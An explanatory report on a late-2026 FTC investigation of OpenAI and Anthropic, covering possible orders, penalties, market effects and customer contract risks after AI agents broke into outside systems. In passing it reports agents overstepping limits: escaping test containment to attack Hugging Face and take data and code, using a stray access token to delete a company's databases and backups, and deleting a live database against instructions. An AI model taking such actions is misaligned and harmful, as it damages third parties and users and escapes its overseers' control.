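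Trump's campaign against state AI rules probably won't stop the suits over break-ins. His December 2025 order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president can't cancel a state law by executive order. The laws in these cases also apply to every business. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group that supports Florida's suit, writes in *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* that "No law has an AI exemption." Although EPIC has taken a side, its statement describes fairly ordinary law.

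OpenAI had a setback on a related question in September, when a federal judge sent Florida's suit back to state court after finding that complete preemption didn't apply, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). Under this rare doctrine, federal law dominates a subject so thoroughly that a state claim becomes a federal one. The ruling decided only which court would hear the case, so OpenAI can still argue in state court that federal law overrides particular claims.

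That argument would be strongest against the parts of Florida's motion that concern what ChatGPT says. In its proposed policy statement, the FTC objects to state laws that make companies alter their models' truthful output, and a ban on first-person language would at least alter the output. California's claims about the Hugging Face attack have much less to do with that objection, because a sealed test environment doesn't change what a chatbot says.

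Congress could override state law more directly by passing a statute. In 2025, the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that exempted generally applicable laws, but the Senate rejected it. A new ban with a similar exemption might leave Bonta's suit largely intact, while a ban without one would give OpenAI a much better argument for dismissal.

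## What could the FTC order the companies to do?

The FTC could require OpenAI and Anthropic to change how they test agents, report incidents and open their records to inspection, possibly for 20 years. Unlike the states, it generally couldn't fine either company for a first violation. Large penalties become possible only after a company breaks an FTC order, including one it agreed to in a settlement. An order would have to name specific precautions, such as cutting hacking tests off from the internet, because a court has thrown out an FTC order that only required reasonable security.

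### How the investigation could end

The mildest outcome is for the FTC to close the investigation. The companies would owe nothing, and the public might never learn the reason.

The next step up is a consent order. FTC staff and the company's lawyers agree on a text, and the company accepts binding duties and gives up its right to challenge the order in court, without admitting that it broke the law. The commissioners then publish the order, normally for 30 days of public comment, before deciding whether to make it final, according to the FTC's overview of its powers (2025).

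If the two sides can't agree, the commissioners can issue an administrative complaint. An FTC administrative law judge holds a trial, either side can appeal to the commissioners, and a company that loses there can go to a federal appeals court. The process took nearly five years for LabMD, from the FTC's complaint in August 2013 to June 2018, when the appeals court threw out the resulting order. At that pace, a case filed in January 2027 would end in late 2031.

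The FTC can also ask a federal judge directly for an injunction under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act. This is the most serious outcome for a company because a judge can restrict its conduct while the case is still going on, and violating the order is contempt of court. But the FTC must have reason to believe that the company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law, and the known break-ins are over. In 2019, the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of an FTC suit against the drug company Shire ViroPharma over conduct that had stopped years earlier. The Ninth Circuit, which covers San Francisco, lets a judge grant an injunction if past violations are likely to recur. The FTC could cite OpenAI's long run of incidents as evidence of that risk, and OpenAI could cite the safeguards it has added since in its defense.

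### When the FTC can fine a company

ABC News noted that FTC investigations can result in civil penalties, as Bot Mutiny relayed. That is true of FTC investigations in general, but Section 5 carries no penalty for a first violation by itself. The FTC can seek one in three main situations:

- The company has broken a final FTC order, including a consent order.
- It has broken an FTC rule against a specific practice, and it knew or should have known that the rule forbade what it did.
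- It has done something that the FTC condemned in a litigated case against someone else, and it actually knew about that decision. The FTC usually proves this by showing that it had sent the company a copy or a summary.

None of these seems to apply to the break-ins. Neither company is publicly known to be under an FTC order, no FTC rule deals with agents that enter other people's systems, and the agency has never litigated such a case to a final order. One rule requires certain companies that hold personal health records to notify people after a breach. The rule might apply if agents had exposed health records that people gave ChatGPT, but nobody has reported this.

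The maximum penalty in all three situations is $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC, which raised it from $51,744 in January 2025. It normally rises with inflation every January, but it didn't in 2026 because a lapse in government funding had left the White House Office of Management and Budget without the October 2025 price data it needed, according to the office's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*. The official online rulebook still listed $53,088 in July 2026 (eCFR, *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts*, 2025).

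### What AMG Capital took away

Until 2021, the FTC could also get money from a first-time offender by asking a federal judge for an injunction under Section 13(b) and an order making the company repay customers or give up its profits. The Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) describes this as the agency's main way of getting money for first-time violations.

The case that ended it involved Scott Tucker, whose companies made payday loans that the FTC considered deceptive. A district court had ordered Tucker to pay $1.27 billion. In *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the ruling that had upheld that order. Section 13(b) mentions only an injunction, which controls future conduct. The justices didn't think Congress had meant to let the FTC skip the administrative process that other parts of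 the Act require before it can collect money.

The FTC can still recover money for consumers, but it must first win an administrative order, wait for all appeals to finish, and then sue again and prove that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was "dishonest or fraudulent". Carelessly leaving a test machine connected to the internet doesn't sound like fraud. Using a claim about safeguards to hide bad results might qualify. The money would only compensate consumers for their losses, though, and few people are known to have lost anything. The companies could agree to pay more in a settlement, but the FTC would have little leverage to insist on it.

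### The same failure before and after an order

Suppose the FTC finds that OpenAI broke Section 5 by letting hacking agents reach the internet for 30 days, during which 700 attacked an outside company. About that many joined the attack on Hugging Face. If this is OpenAI's first violation, it owes no civil penalty. It might sign a consent order and pay nothing, as the photo app developer Everalbum did in 2021, according to Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm*.

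Now suppose that OpenAI's consent order required it to keep hacking agents off the internet, and the same thing happens again. The FTC can ask a court for penalties, and the maximum depends on how the court counts violations:

| What counts as a violation | Calculation | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each day the test stayed connected | 30 × $53,088 | $1,592,640 |
| Each agent that joined the attack | 700 × $53,088 | $37,161,600 |
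| Each agent on each day | 700 × 30 × $53,088 | $1,114,848,000 |

The third count assumes that all 700 agents were online every day, and a judge could set the penalty well below the maximum. Even so, the wording of the order could make a large difference to the penalty. A clause forbidding OpenAI to connect "a test" would favour the lowest figure, while one forbidding it to connect "any agent" would support the higher ones.

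Penalties for breaking FTC orders can be large. Facebook settled with the FTC in 2012 over its privacy promises and paid no fine. In 2019, it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken the 2012 order.

### What past orders have required

Nearly every FTC order over deception limits what the company can say. Everalbum told users of its Ever app that it wouldn't apply facial recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on, but the FTC said the company had switched it on automatically for everyone outside three US states and the European Union. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* barred Everalbum from misrepresenting how it collected, used, deleted or protected people's information. A similar clause could bar OpenAI or Anthropic from misstating how well it contains its agents or how many attacks its filters would stop. Such a clause would be easy to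 follow, but it wouldn't make the tests any safer.

Security programmes with outside assessments would be more useful. The order against LabMD required an independent professional to assess the laboratory's security every two years for 20 years. OpenAI's agents went from leaving a stray file on a server to attacking another company in about nine weeks, so assessors would need to review agent testing far more often.

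Rite Aid's 2023 settlement is a useful precedent for work with contractors. A 2010 order already required Rite Aid to make sure its suppliers protected customers' data, but the FTC alleged that the company had done many of its supplier checks orally and had no documents to back them up. The FTC could require AI companies to test each contractor's environment and record the result, which would directly address the misunderstanding behind Anthropic's four intrusions. Rite Aid's chief executive also has to certify every year that the company is following its order, which makes it harder for executives to leave compliance to engineers.

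Many FTC data security orders, including the 2021 order against the video-call company Zoom, require the company to report breaches to the agency. The usual clause covers leaks of customers' personal information that other laws already require the company to report. It would probably not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents took someone else's data. An order about agents would have to define an incident differently, for example as any case where an agent under test reaches an outside system without permission from that system's owner.

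An order to report incidents would also need to require the companies to search their test records regularly. Anthropic didn't find its January intrusion until August, and a rule requiring it to report within three days of discovery would not have made it find the intrusion sooner. Without a search requirement, a company could have fewer incidents to report simply because it searched less.

### Deleting models and banning technology

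The order also gave Everalbum 30 days to delete the photos and videos of users who had deactivated their accounts, and 90 days to delete any model or algorithm it had developed even partly with biometric information from Ever's users. A company officer had to confirm each deletion under penalty of perjury.

Deletion keeps a company from profiting from data it should never have used. It would be an appropriate remedy for the private data and four code repositories that OpenAI's agents took from Hugging Face, if OpenAI still has copies, but deleting a whole model would be much harder to justify. The FTC might argue that a model is partly a product of misconduct if its training rewarded break-ins, as one of OpenAI's exercises did, but nothing suggests that this exercise harmed consumers. Everalbum would be a closer precedent if OpenAI had broken a promise by training on ChatGPT users' images,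 but the known failure is that its agents posted those images on outside websites.

The FTC can also ban a company from using a technology. It alleged that Rite Aid employees, acting on false facial recognition alerts, had followed people around stores, searched them and called the police. The settlement barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to stop using any similar biometric system whose risks to consumers it couldn't control.

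A five-year ban on testing agents' hacking skills would be a mistake, because developers would release models without knowing what they could do. The tests would keep most of their value if the FTC only banned running them with a route to the internet. The ban would have to cover indirect routes too, such as the package server that OpenAI's agents used.

Sealed tests, documented checks on contractors and prompt reporting are the terms that best fit the incidents. Each corresponds to something that went wrong, and none would stop either company from selling its products.

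### Why an order has to be specific

The order against LabMD required a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information. To explain why a court couldn't enforce that, Tjoflat imagined a hearing on whether LabMD had broken the order. The FTC's expert testifies that a reasonable programme would include a certain measure, and LabMD's equally qualified expert disagrees. The order gives the judge no basis for deciding who is right, so the FTC can't prove a violation. If the judge sides with the agency anyway, he has in effect added a new term to the order. The FTC can then come back to ask for more terms, and the court soon ends up helping to run the business.

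The opinion also described an order that might have survived, one requiring LabMD to make it impossible for employees to install unauthorised programs, such as the one that exposed its patients' records.

The same approach works for agents. Nobody has publicly proposed the terms below, but they show the difference:

| Too vague to enforce safely | Specific enough to test |
|---|---|
| Use reasonable safeguards when testing agents | Run hacking tests only on machines with no direct or indirect route to the internet |
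| Respond appropriately to alerts | Stop a test within one hour of an alert that an agent has reached an outside system |
| Supervise contractors adequately | Test each contractor's environment for internet access before the first run, and keep the results |

Under the vague version of the rule on alerts, OpenAI could argue that letting its test continue in June was a defensible judgement at the time. The FTC could check compliance with the specific version using only the time of the alert and the time the test stopped.

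The drawback of specific terms is that FTC orders often last 20 years, and a list of technical measures written in 2027 could be useless by 2030. It may be better for the FTC to specify a result and let the company choose how to achieve it. For example, an order could forbid any agent under test from contacting a system that isn't on a written list. That rule is clear and should last, but it would make a company liable for an escape even if it had taken every sensible precaution. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably ask for an exception for escapes that they detect, stop and report quickly.

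*LabMD* binds courts only in the southeastern states that the Eleventh Circuit covers, and it concerned an order the company had fought. But a company that agrees to vague terms could raise the same objection when the FTC later seeks penalties. Debevoise's *LabMD Beats FTC in Cybersecurity Appeal* (2018) pointed out that most of the agency's existing data security settlements had similar wording, which put their enforceability in doubt. The FTC said in 2020 that it had since made its orders more specific.

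### Does the FTC want to impose an order?

The FTC's treatment of the AI writing company Rytr suggests some reluctance to impose orders on AI companies. In 2024, Rytr agreed to stop offering any service that generated reviews. On 22 December 2025, the commission voted 2–0 to cancel that agreement. The vote was the agency's first action under the White House's AI Action Plan, which told it to review its past orders, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*.

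The commissioners gave two reasons in the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*. The first was that the original complaint didn't show that Rytr had broken the law, since it never alleged that any customer had published a false review. The second was that an order that corrected no violation didn't benefit consumers, so it "unduly burdens" AI innovation. According to the FTC, the head of its consumer protection bureau said the agency would promote innovation by targeting "fraud and tangible consumer harm".

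Ferguson and his colleagues have sounded tougher in 2026. He has said that the people who operate rogue AI are responsible for what it does, and the agency has demanded documents and then executives' testimony. This stance can be reconciled with the agency's position on Rytr, because Rytr only supplied a tool, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic were running the agents themselves.

But the decision limits what the FTC can do without contradicting itself. If an order is worthless when the complaint doesn't show a violation, the agency shouldn't accept a settlement over agents that rests on a weak theory of consumer injury, even if the company is willing to sign. The companies' lawyers will also quote the passage about burdens on innovation whenever FTC staff propose something expensive. The commission seems more likely to seek limits on what the companies can claim, containment rules and reporting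 duties than to order a company to delete a model or stop selling agents. It could also decide that the companies have fixed the problem and close the case.

### What an order would add to the companies' own measures

Both companies have tightened their rules since July without an order. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

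In November, OpenAI described its new rules in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Its most advanced models now train without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment for holes. A central system can stop a model's output in a training or testing job within 35 seconds of a halt order. The company also prepares safety cases, which are written, evidence-backed arguments that a model is safe enough for its next use. Staff must review a model before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

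Anthropic has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it trusts its monitoring. Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and it will wait 14 days before using each new model for research into making models more capable.

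Some of these steps probably go further than the FTC could order. For instance, it would struggle to justify a six-week training delay as a remedy for past harm to consumers. The delay also may not achieve much, because the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The restrictions on internet access are more relevant to the break-ins and closely resemble what a well-drafted order would require.

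The main difference is that the FTC could enforce an order. Anthropic can reconnect its evaluations whenever it decides its monitoring is good enough, and OpenAI can rewrite its rules if a competitor gets ahead. If either company publicly promised a safeguard and secretly dropped it, the FTC could allege deception, but that would be a first violation with no civil penalty. Under an order, dropping the same safeguard could cost up to $53,088 a day, or much more, depending on how the court counted violations.

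An order would also let the FTC check whether a company was complying. Everalbum's order required it to file a sworn compliance report after a year and hand over records within ten days of a written request. FTC staff could also interview any employee who agreed to talk, and could pose as customers. Nobody outside OpenAI currently has comparable rights to confirm that its 35-second stop works. Staff chose not to stop the test in June, so speed wasn't the main problem then. A binding rule that certain alerts must halt a test would take that choice away from staff.

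An order still works only if the commission is willing to enforce it. The FTC's order against Rytr was supposed to last for years, but the agency cancelled it after 12 months. According to one lawyer's count in FKKS's *No More Rytrs Block*, the FTC reopened more of its orders in 2025 than in any previous year. If OpenAI or Anthropic signed a 20-year order in 2027, it could reasonably hope to be released long before the order expired.

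## Could such orders change who holds power in the AI market?

An ordinary FTC order probably wouldn't shift much market power by itself. Sealed tests, outside assessments and incident reports would cost OpenAI and Anthropic very little compared with their revenue. If every developer had to meet the same terms, though, the cost would fall hardest on small ones, which would protect the leaders. An order that held back a new model could instead let rivals catch up, but the FTC would struggle to justify one.

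### The market in late 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic are close competitors for business customers. Ramp, a US corporate card and payment software company, tracks how many of its customers pay each AI developer. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) puts Anthropic ahead in October. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, was a distant third but growing fastest.

| Share of Ramp's businesses paying | May | September | October |
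|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 41% | 43.7% | 44.8% |
| OpenAI | 39% | 40.6% | 40.6% |
| SpaceXAI | Not given | 4.1% | 6.3% |

The May figures come from Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026), a French article on Ramp's data. Many businesses pay more than one developer. Only 56.8% of Ramp's customers paid for any AI in October, so at least 28.6% must have paid both OpenAI and Anthropic.

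*AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that the index covers more than 85,000 US businesses and counts any payment during the month. A firm that spends $20 therefore counts as much as one that spends $20 million, although large spenders matter far more to the developers. Kharazian found that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the two leaders' revenue. He gives no figure for Google. Because Google includes AI in its office software, some businesses may use its AI without making a separate payment that Ramp could see.

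ChatGPT is well ahead among consumers. The marketing firm Graphite estimated that it had 61.35 billion of the 76 billion web and app sessions across six chatbots in September, leaving less than 20% for the other five (EconoTimes, 2026, *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions*). In July, however, the data company Similarweb described the market as splintering (Constantin, 2026, *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads*). Both descriptions can be right if ChatGPT's rivals are growing quickly from a small base. Claude's visits, for example, had risen 540% (Rijo, 2026, *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*).

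Google is hard to place here too, because it also puts AI answers in its search results. Southern (2026) writes in *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison* that Graphite no longer compares AI with search engines in its report because it can't do so reliably.

The leaders also compete with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best of these are Chinese and trail the leading American models by some months.

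### Has the FTC announced a competition theory?

The FTC hasn't announced a competition theory in this investigation. Its statement to CBS News mentioned only consumer protection. Section 5 also forbids unfair methods of competition, so the agency could open a competition case, but nobody has reported that it plans to.

The FTC has previously looked at competition in AI, in a study separate from these orders. Its January 2025 staff report on AI partnerships warned that deals between cloud companies and developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic could make it harder for others to get computing power and skilled staff.

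Competition could still come up in a consumer protection case, because benefits to competition are part of the unfairness test. OpenAI could argue that testing its models quickly helps it compete, and that strict limits would leave customers with fewer good products.

### What compliance would cost

If complying with an order cost $50 million a year, it would take 0.1% of revenue from a leader with $50 billion in yearly revenue and 25% from a small developer with $200 million. All these numbers are hypothetical.

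| Who pays, and how much | Cost to the leader | Cost to the small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Both pay $50 million | 0.1% of revenue | 25% of revenue |
| Both pay $5 million plus 0.1% of revenue | 0.11% of revenue | 2.6% of revenue |
| Only the leader pays $50 million | 0.1% of revenue | Nothing |

Assuming both companies pay the same amount probably exaggerates the difference between them, because a small developer runs fewer tests and has fewer records to search. But even if part of the cost grows with revenue, the small developer spends a share of its revenue about 24 times as large as the leader's.

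If only the leader pays, the small developer gains almost nothing. The leader could pass on the whole cost by raising its prices 0.1%. By comparison, Kharazian found that the average price per million tokens, the chunks of text that models read and write, fell 21% in one month.

Anthropic is about the size of the leader in this example. It took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of its share prospectus. At that rate, it took in $50 million about every six and a half hours.

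An order could also slow the two companies down, for example if engineers had to wait for an assessor before each round of tests. The rivals best placed to benefit are other large companies. Google has its own money and computing power, and Musk's SpaceX raised $75 billion when it went public in June. Slower tests at OpenAI wouldn't help a start-up afford to train a leading model. But officials have called the investigation industry-wide, so the larger rivals could face orders too.

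### How one company's order becomes everyone's standard

A consent order binds only the company that signs it, but other companies read it too. The law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argued in 2014 that companies' lawyers study FTC privacy settlements much as they would court decisions, to learn what the agency expects. Large customers or insurers could also copy an order's terms into their contracts, and the self-regulatory organisation that the White House task force may allow could adopt them too.

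Whether this would hurt small developers depends partly on whether they can share the cost. A contractor could build one sealed test environment and rent it to many small developers. Outside assessments are harder to share because the assessor has to examine each developer's own systems. Few organisations can currently do this, and if the leading developers booked most of their time, a small developer could wait months for a review even if it was willing to pay.

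### Would customers leave after a disclosure?

The evidence so far suggests that most such orders wouldn't change who holds power in the AI market. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed serious incidents between July and October, yet more of the businesses that use Ramp were paying each company in October than in May. The share paying Anthropic rose 1.1 percentage points in October, the month the public learned about the visa applications and the false murder tip.

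The disclosures could still have had an effect. Both companies might have grown faster without them, and a customer could have kept paying but spent less. Anthropic had a disappointing third quarter relative to OpenAI, but Mowshowitz mainly blames the quality of its models, not its incidents.

Businesses can easily switch AI providers. Begeek reports that they change models according to performance, price and data restrictions. At least half of Ramp's AI customers already pay both OpenAI and Anthropic. But a customer alarmed by OpenAI's agents might not find Anthropic's record much more reassuring.

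A rival with fewer known incidents could therefore gain the most. SpaceXAI gained the most in October, though Kharazian credits its coding product and a popular consumer agent. If the FTC required only OpenAI and Anthropic to publish their incidents, other developers might look safer only because they disclosed less. Requiring every developer to publish would let customers compare them more fairly. If even a few of the biggest spenders read the disclosures carefully, their decisions could shift a large share of the revenue.

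### What a delayed model would cost

OpenAI halted the release of its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September after the model did poorly in safety testing, Walker reported. This voluntary halt provides a rough test of how such an order might affect the market. The share of Ramp's businesses paying OpenAI stayed flat in October, while SpaceXAI's share rose 2.2 points. But spending on OpenAI's models rose 2.1% that month, compared with 0.5% for Anthropic's. One month without a new model evidently did OpenAI little harm, though its existing models were still on sale.

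A longer restriction could be much more expensive. Kharazian found that the two companies' top models, which include Anthropic's Opus and OpenAI's Astra, accounted for 69.5% of spending in October. If a delay cost the hypothetical leader 2% of its yearly revenue, the loss would be $1 billion, 20 times the $50 million compliance bill.

A delay also helps rivals only if they keep developing their own models. A developer that is six months behind and maintains its pace would close about a quarter of the gap during a six-week delay, while one that was already level would take the lead. Anthropic seems to think it can withstand a delay of that length. Mowshowitz took its prospectus to mean that the company wouldn't slow down on its own, but about a month later Amodei postponed its next training run by at least six weeks.

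Some customers don't need the best model. Customer service accounted for 13.3% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, up from 0.8% in June, and Kharazian expects much of this work to suit cheaper, faster models. That gives open-weight developers a chance to win business even if their models never match the best ones.

### The share listings

Anthropic's IPO provides some evidence. On 19 November, the company raised a record $81.3 billion by selling shares at $83 each, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares closed at just over $97 on a day when US stock indexes hit seven-month lows.

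Anthropic's IPO prospectus warned investors about the FTC investigation, the company's possible liability for its agents, and models that had escaped testing, according to *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026). The prospectus also linked the risk of disproportionate scrutiny to Anthropic's views on safety, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026).

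The investigation didn't prevent Anthropic's IPO, but it may have lowered the price if investors demanded a discount for the legal risk before trading began. Falling enthusiasm for AI seems to have been a bigger obstacle for other companies. *Anthropic IPO stands alone as AI market jitters sideline others* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only company left on a once-busy autumn calendar of technology listings.

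OpenAI filed confidentially in June for a listing that could value it at nearly $1 trillion, according to *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026). On 12 September, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reported that Altman had ruled out listing in 2026, citing the company's work on safety and alignment. News of the FTC investigation came 18 days later, so the investigation can't explain the decision unless OpenAI already knew about it.

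When OpenAI goes public, it will have to tell investors about any large investigation still open. An open investigation could worry them more than a final order, because they could read the order and estimate its cost. Mowshowitz counts about $800 billion in computing commitments at Anthropic alone, so access to investors' money matters a great deal in this market. If the investigation made it harder for OpenAI to raise money, it could shift power towards Anthropic more than the cost of complying with any order would.

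### What happened after Europe's privacy law

The best evidence that regulation can favour large companies comes from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and measuring traffic. A week after the law took effect, their use of suppliers had fallen 15% for visitors in the EU. The websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, especially Google and Facebook, so concentration among suppliers rose 17%.

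The overall rise in concentration had disappeared by the end of 2018, though it lasted in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely. A temporary rise is weak evidence that safety duties would entrench the leading AI companies for years.

Christian Peukert and colleagues, in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect until six months after. They found that Google lost less business than its competitors and gained market share. Websites that didn't have to follow the law changed their behaviour too, which supports the idea that one set of rules can become a wider standard. But this also left no clearly unaffected group to compare with, which makes it harder to separate the law's effect from other changes at the time.

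New entrants may have suffered more than existing competitors. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, by Rebecca Janssen and colleagues, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. It estimated that GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the number of new ones.

The comparison with AI has limits. Apps are cheap to make, so a modest legal cost can deter someone from making one, whereas training a leading AI model already requires enormous spending. The GDPR also covered every company that handled Europeans' data, so it resembles an industry-wide standard much more than an order against two companies.

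There doesn't seem to be a comparable study of how FTC privacy orders affected large platforms. The nearest evidence is from Facebook, which was bound by a 2012 order that didn't apply to its competitors, yet grew its yearly revenue about elevenfold by 2018. Its shares rose in July 2019 when the press reported the $5 billion penalty for breaking that order. This suggests that an order needn't weaken a dominant company, but it doesn't show what a well-enforced order would do.

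### Do the leaders want a moat?

Ferguson believes that leading AI companies want rules that would shut out smaller competitors. The cost example and the research on the GDPR both show that rules could have that effect, whether or not anyone intends it.

The companies' public statements suggest that a company can't safely slow down while its rivals continue. OpenAI objected to Florida's motion because it wanted policies for the whole industry. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic likewise describes slowing down in its prospectus as something for the industry to do together, and says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed in using AI to improve AI.

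A leading AI company might call for rules that cover everyone because it wants to burden small competitors or because it fears being the only company to slow down, so the call alone doesn't reveal its motive. Its position on exemptions is more informative. In 2025, Anthropic endorsed California's law on advanced AI, which reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. That endorsement is hard to reconcile with a plan to burden start-ups, although such a law could still burden a mid-sized challenger.

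Both sides may exaggerate the effect of consumer protection orders. Judging by the sums involved, ordinary compliance costs are probably too small to affect a market in which computing power, model quality and price decide who wins. The case is weaker for an order that delays a major model, or for terms that spread to companies with a fraction of the leaders' revenue.

### Which remedies would help the leaders?

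The effect of a remedy depends mostly on who has to follow it:

| Remedy | Only OpenAI and Anthropic | Every developer |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on safety claims | Weakens a selling point | Little effect |
| Sealed hacking tests | Small cost | Manageable if small developers can share an environment |
| Frequent outside assessments | Small cost, some delay | Favours the leaders |
| Public incident reports | Could make rivals look safer than they are | Lets customers compare developers |
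| Holding back or deleting a model | Helps large rivals most | Helps developers outside the FTC's reach |

If frequent outside assessments became a general standard, they would entrench the leading companies more than any other requirement, because they are expensive and few organisations can carry them out. An order to delete a model would weaken OpenAI or Anthropic the most, but the FTC has little basis for issuing one over these incidents.

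The FTC could avoid much of the harm to small developers by basing duties on what a company does. A rule for anyone who tests an agent's hacking skills with its filters off would cover the tests behind the worst break-ins. A start-up that builds a customer service agent and never runs such tests would have no compliance costs.

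## What do the demands mean for businesses that use these agents?

The FTC's demands place no duty on OpenAI's or Anthropic's customers, who face a bigger risk from their own contracts. Both companies hold the customer responsible for what its agent does, and their standard terms don't cover claims from a third party whose system the agent enters. Insurers are also removing AI coverage from ordinary policies. A business can also lose access to its agent with a few hours' notice, as some of Anthropic's customers did in June, when a government order led the company to withdraw its two newest models.

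### Incidents in customers' hands

Most of the known incidents happened during the developers' own training and testing. In the best-documented cases from customers' everyday use, however, the agent damaged the business using it.

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit, built on Anthropic's models, deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told the agent not to change anything. In April 2026, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, lost its main database and the backups in about nine seconds. Its founder, Jer Crane, said a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage.

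Both accounts come mainly from the customers. Businesses have little reason to publicise such mistakes, so nobody knows how common they are. Neither agent attacked an outsider, but the PocketOS agent used access that nobody had meant to give it, and the same behaviour could easily take an agent into someone else's system.

### Customer records in the FTC's files

The four categories of documents that Curi's source described don't specifically include customers' files, but OpenAI's or Anthropic's records of a security incident might contain a customer's bug report or a transcript of the customer's agent at work. Their marketing files might include emails in which a salesperson assured a customer that the agent was safe.

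Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* treat everything a customer sends to Claude, and everything Claude sends back, as the customer's confidential information. Anthropic can still disclose it if the law requires, but must notify the customer promptly, unless the law forbids that, and cooperate with any attempt to prevent or narrow the disclosure. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement requires OpenAI to make reasonable efforts to notify the customer before disclosing anything, but doesn't promise cooperation.

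Neither clause gives the customer a veto. Realistically, the customer can at most ask the company to remove names or to offer FTC staff a sample instead of everything. The agency would keep the material confidential but could share it with Congress and other law enforcement agencies.

Some customers have agreements under which Anthropic stores none of their data, which would leave little for the FTC to demand. But Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* override those agreements for what the company calls "Covered Models", so Anthropic can keep those prompts and answers and review them for safety. Customers can ask Anthropic to destroy their confidential information, but the company may keep whatever the law requires, which would include anything it must preserve for the investigation.

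### A demand to a customer

Curi's source expected "third party AI organizations" to receive demands later. These are more likely to be evaluators and testing contractors than a retailer or a bank that uses Claude. But a large customer might also have useful evidence, such as sales presentations, incident notices or its own tests of an agent. If it received a demand, it would have the same deadlines and rights to object as the AI companies.

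The confidentiality clauses also bind the customer. A customer required to hand over documents that Anthropic or OpenAI gave it in confidence would have to notify that company. For example, the security audit reports that OpenAI gives customers are confidential under its agreement.

### Putting an agent in front of consumers

A business that offers an agent to consumers is responsible under Section 5 for its own claims and safeguards. If a travel site advertises that its booking agent never spends more than the customer has approved, the site is responsible for that claim even if another company built the model. An assurance from OpenAI might help show that the site had a reasonable basis for the claim, but the FTC would probably also ask whether the site had tested the spending limit itself.

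The closest precedent is the Rite Aid case, in which the FTC charged the pharmacy chain over its use of facial recognition technology from outside suppliers.

The FTC's September 2025 study orders to seven chatbot companies give some idea of what it might ask. The agency asked how the companies told users about a product's capabilities, intended audience, possible harms and data handling, and how they monitored compliance with their own rules. A business that can't answer the same questions about its own agent isn't ready for an investigation.

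Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires an agent that deals directly with the public to disclose that it is an AI. If the agent recommends whom to hire or whether to approve a loan, a qualified person must normally review the recommendation before anyone acts on it. Breaking these rules wouldn't in itself violate Section 5, but the business could have to pay Anthropic's legal costs if someone sued over the breach.

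### Claims from the owners of other websites

A website's owner can sue over an agent's conduct without waiting for the FTC. Under the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a victim can sue someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, though the victim must usually have lost at least $5,000 within a year. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit thought collecting data from pages open to everyone probably didn't count as unauthorised access.

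Pages behind a login are riskier, even if the agent has a valid password. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a browser whose agent can enter a shopper's Amazon account and buy things. In March 2026, a federal judge found that Amazon was likely to win because the agent had the shopper's permission but not Amazon's. This was one judge's preliminary view, and an appeals court then paused her order. If she is right, a supplier could forbid agents on its site and sue a business customer that used one, even if the agent logged in with the customer's own password.

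It is less clear how "intentionally" applies if no person chose to enter the system. Intent is easier to prove if a business leaves the agent running after a complaint. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for continuing to access Facebook's computers after Facebook had told it to stop.

A contract claim usually doesn't require intent. Nearly every state has a law under which software can form a binding contract even if nobody reviewed what it did. An agent that clicks "I agree" may therefore bind the business to a website's terms, including a ban on agents.

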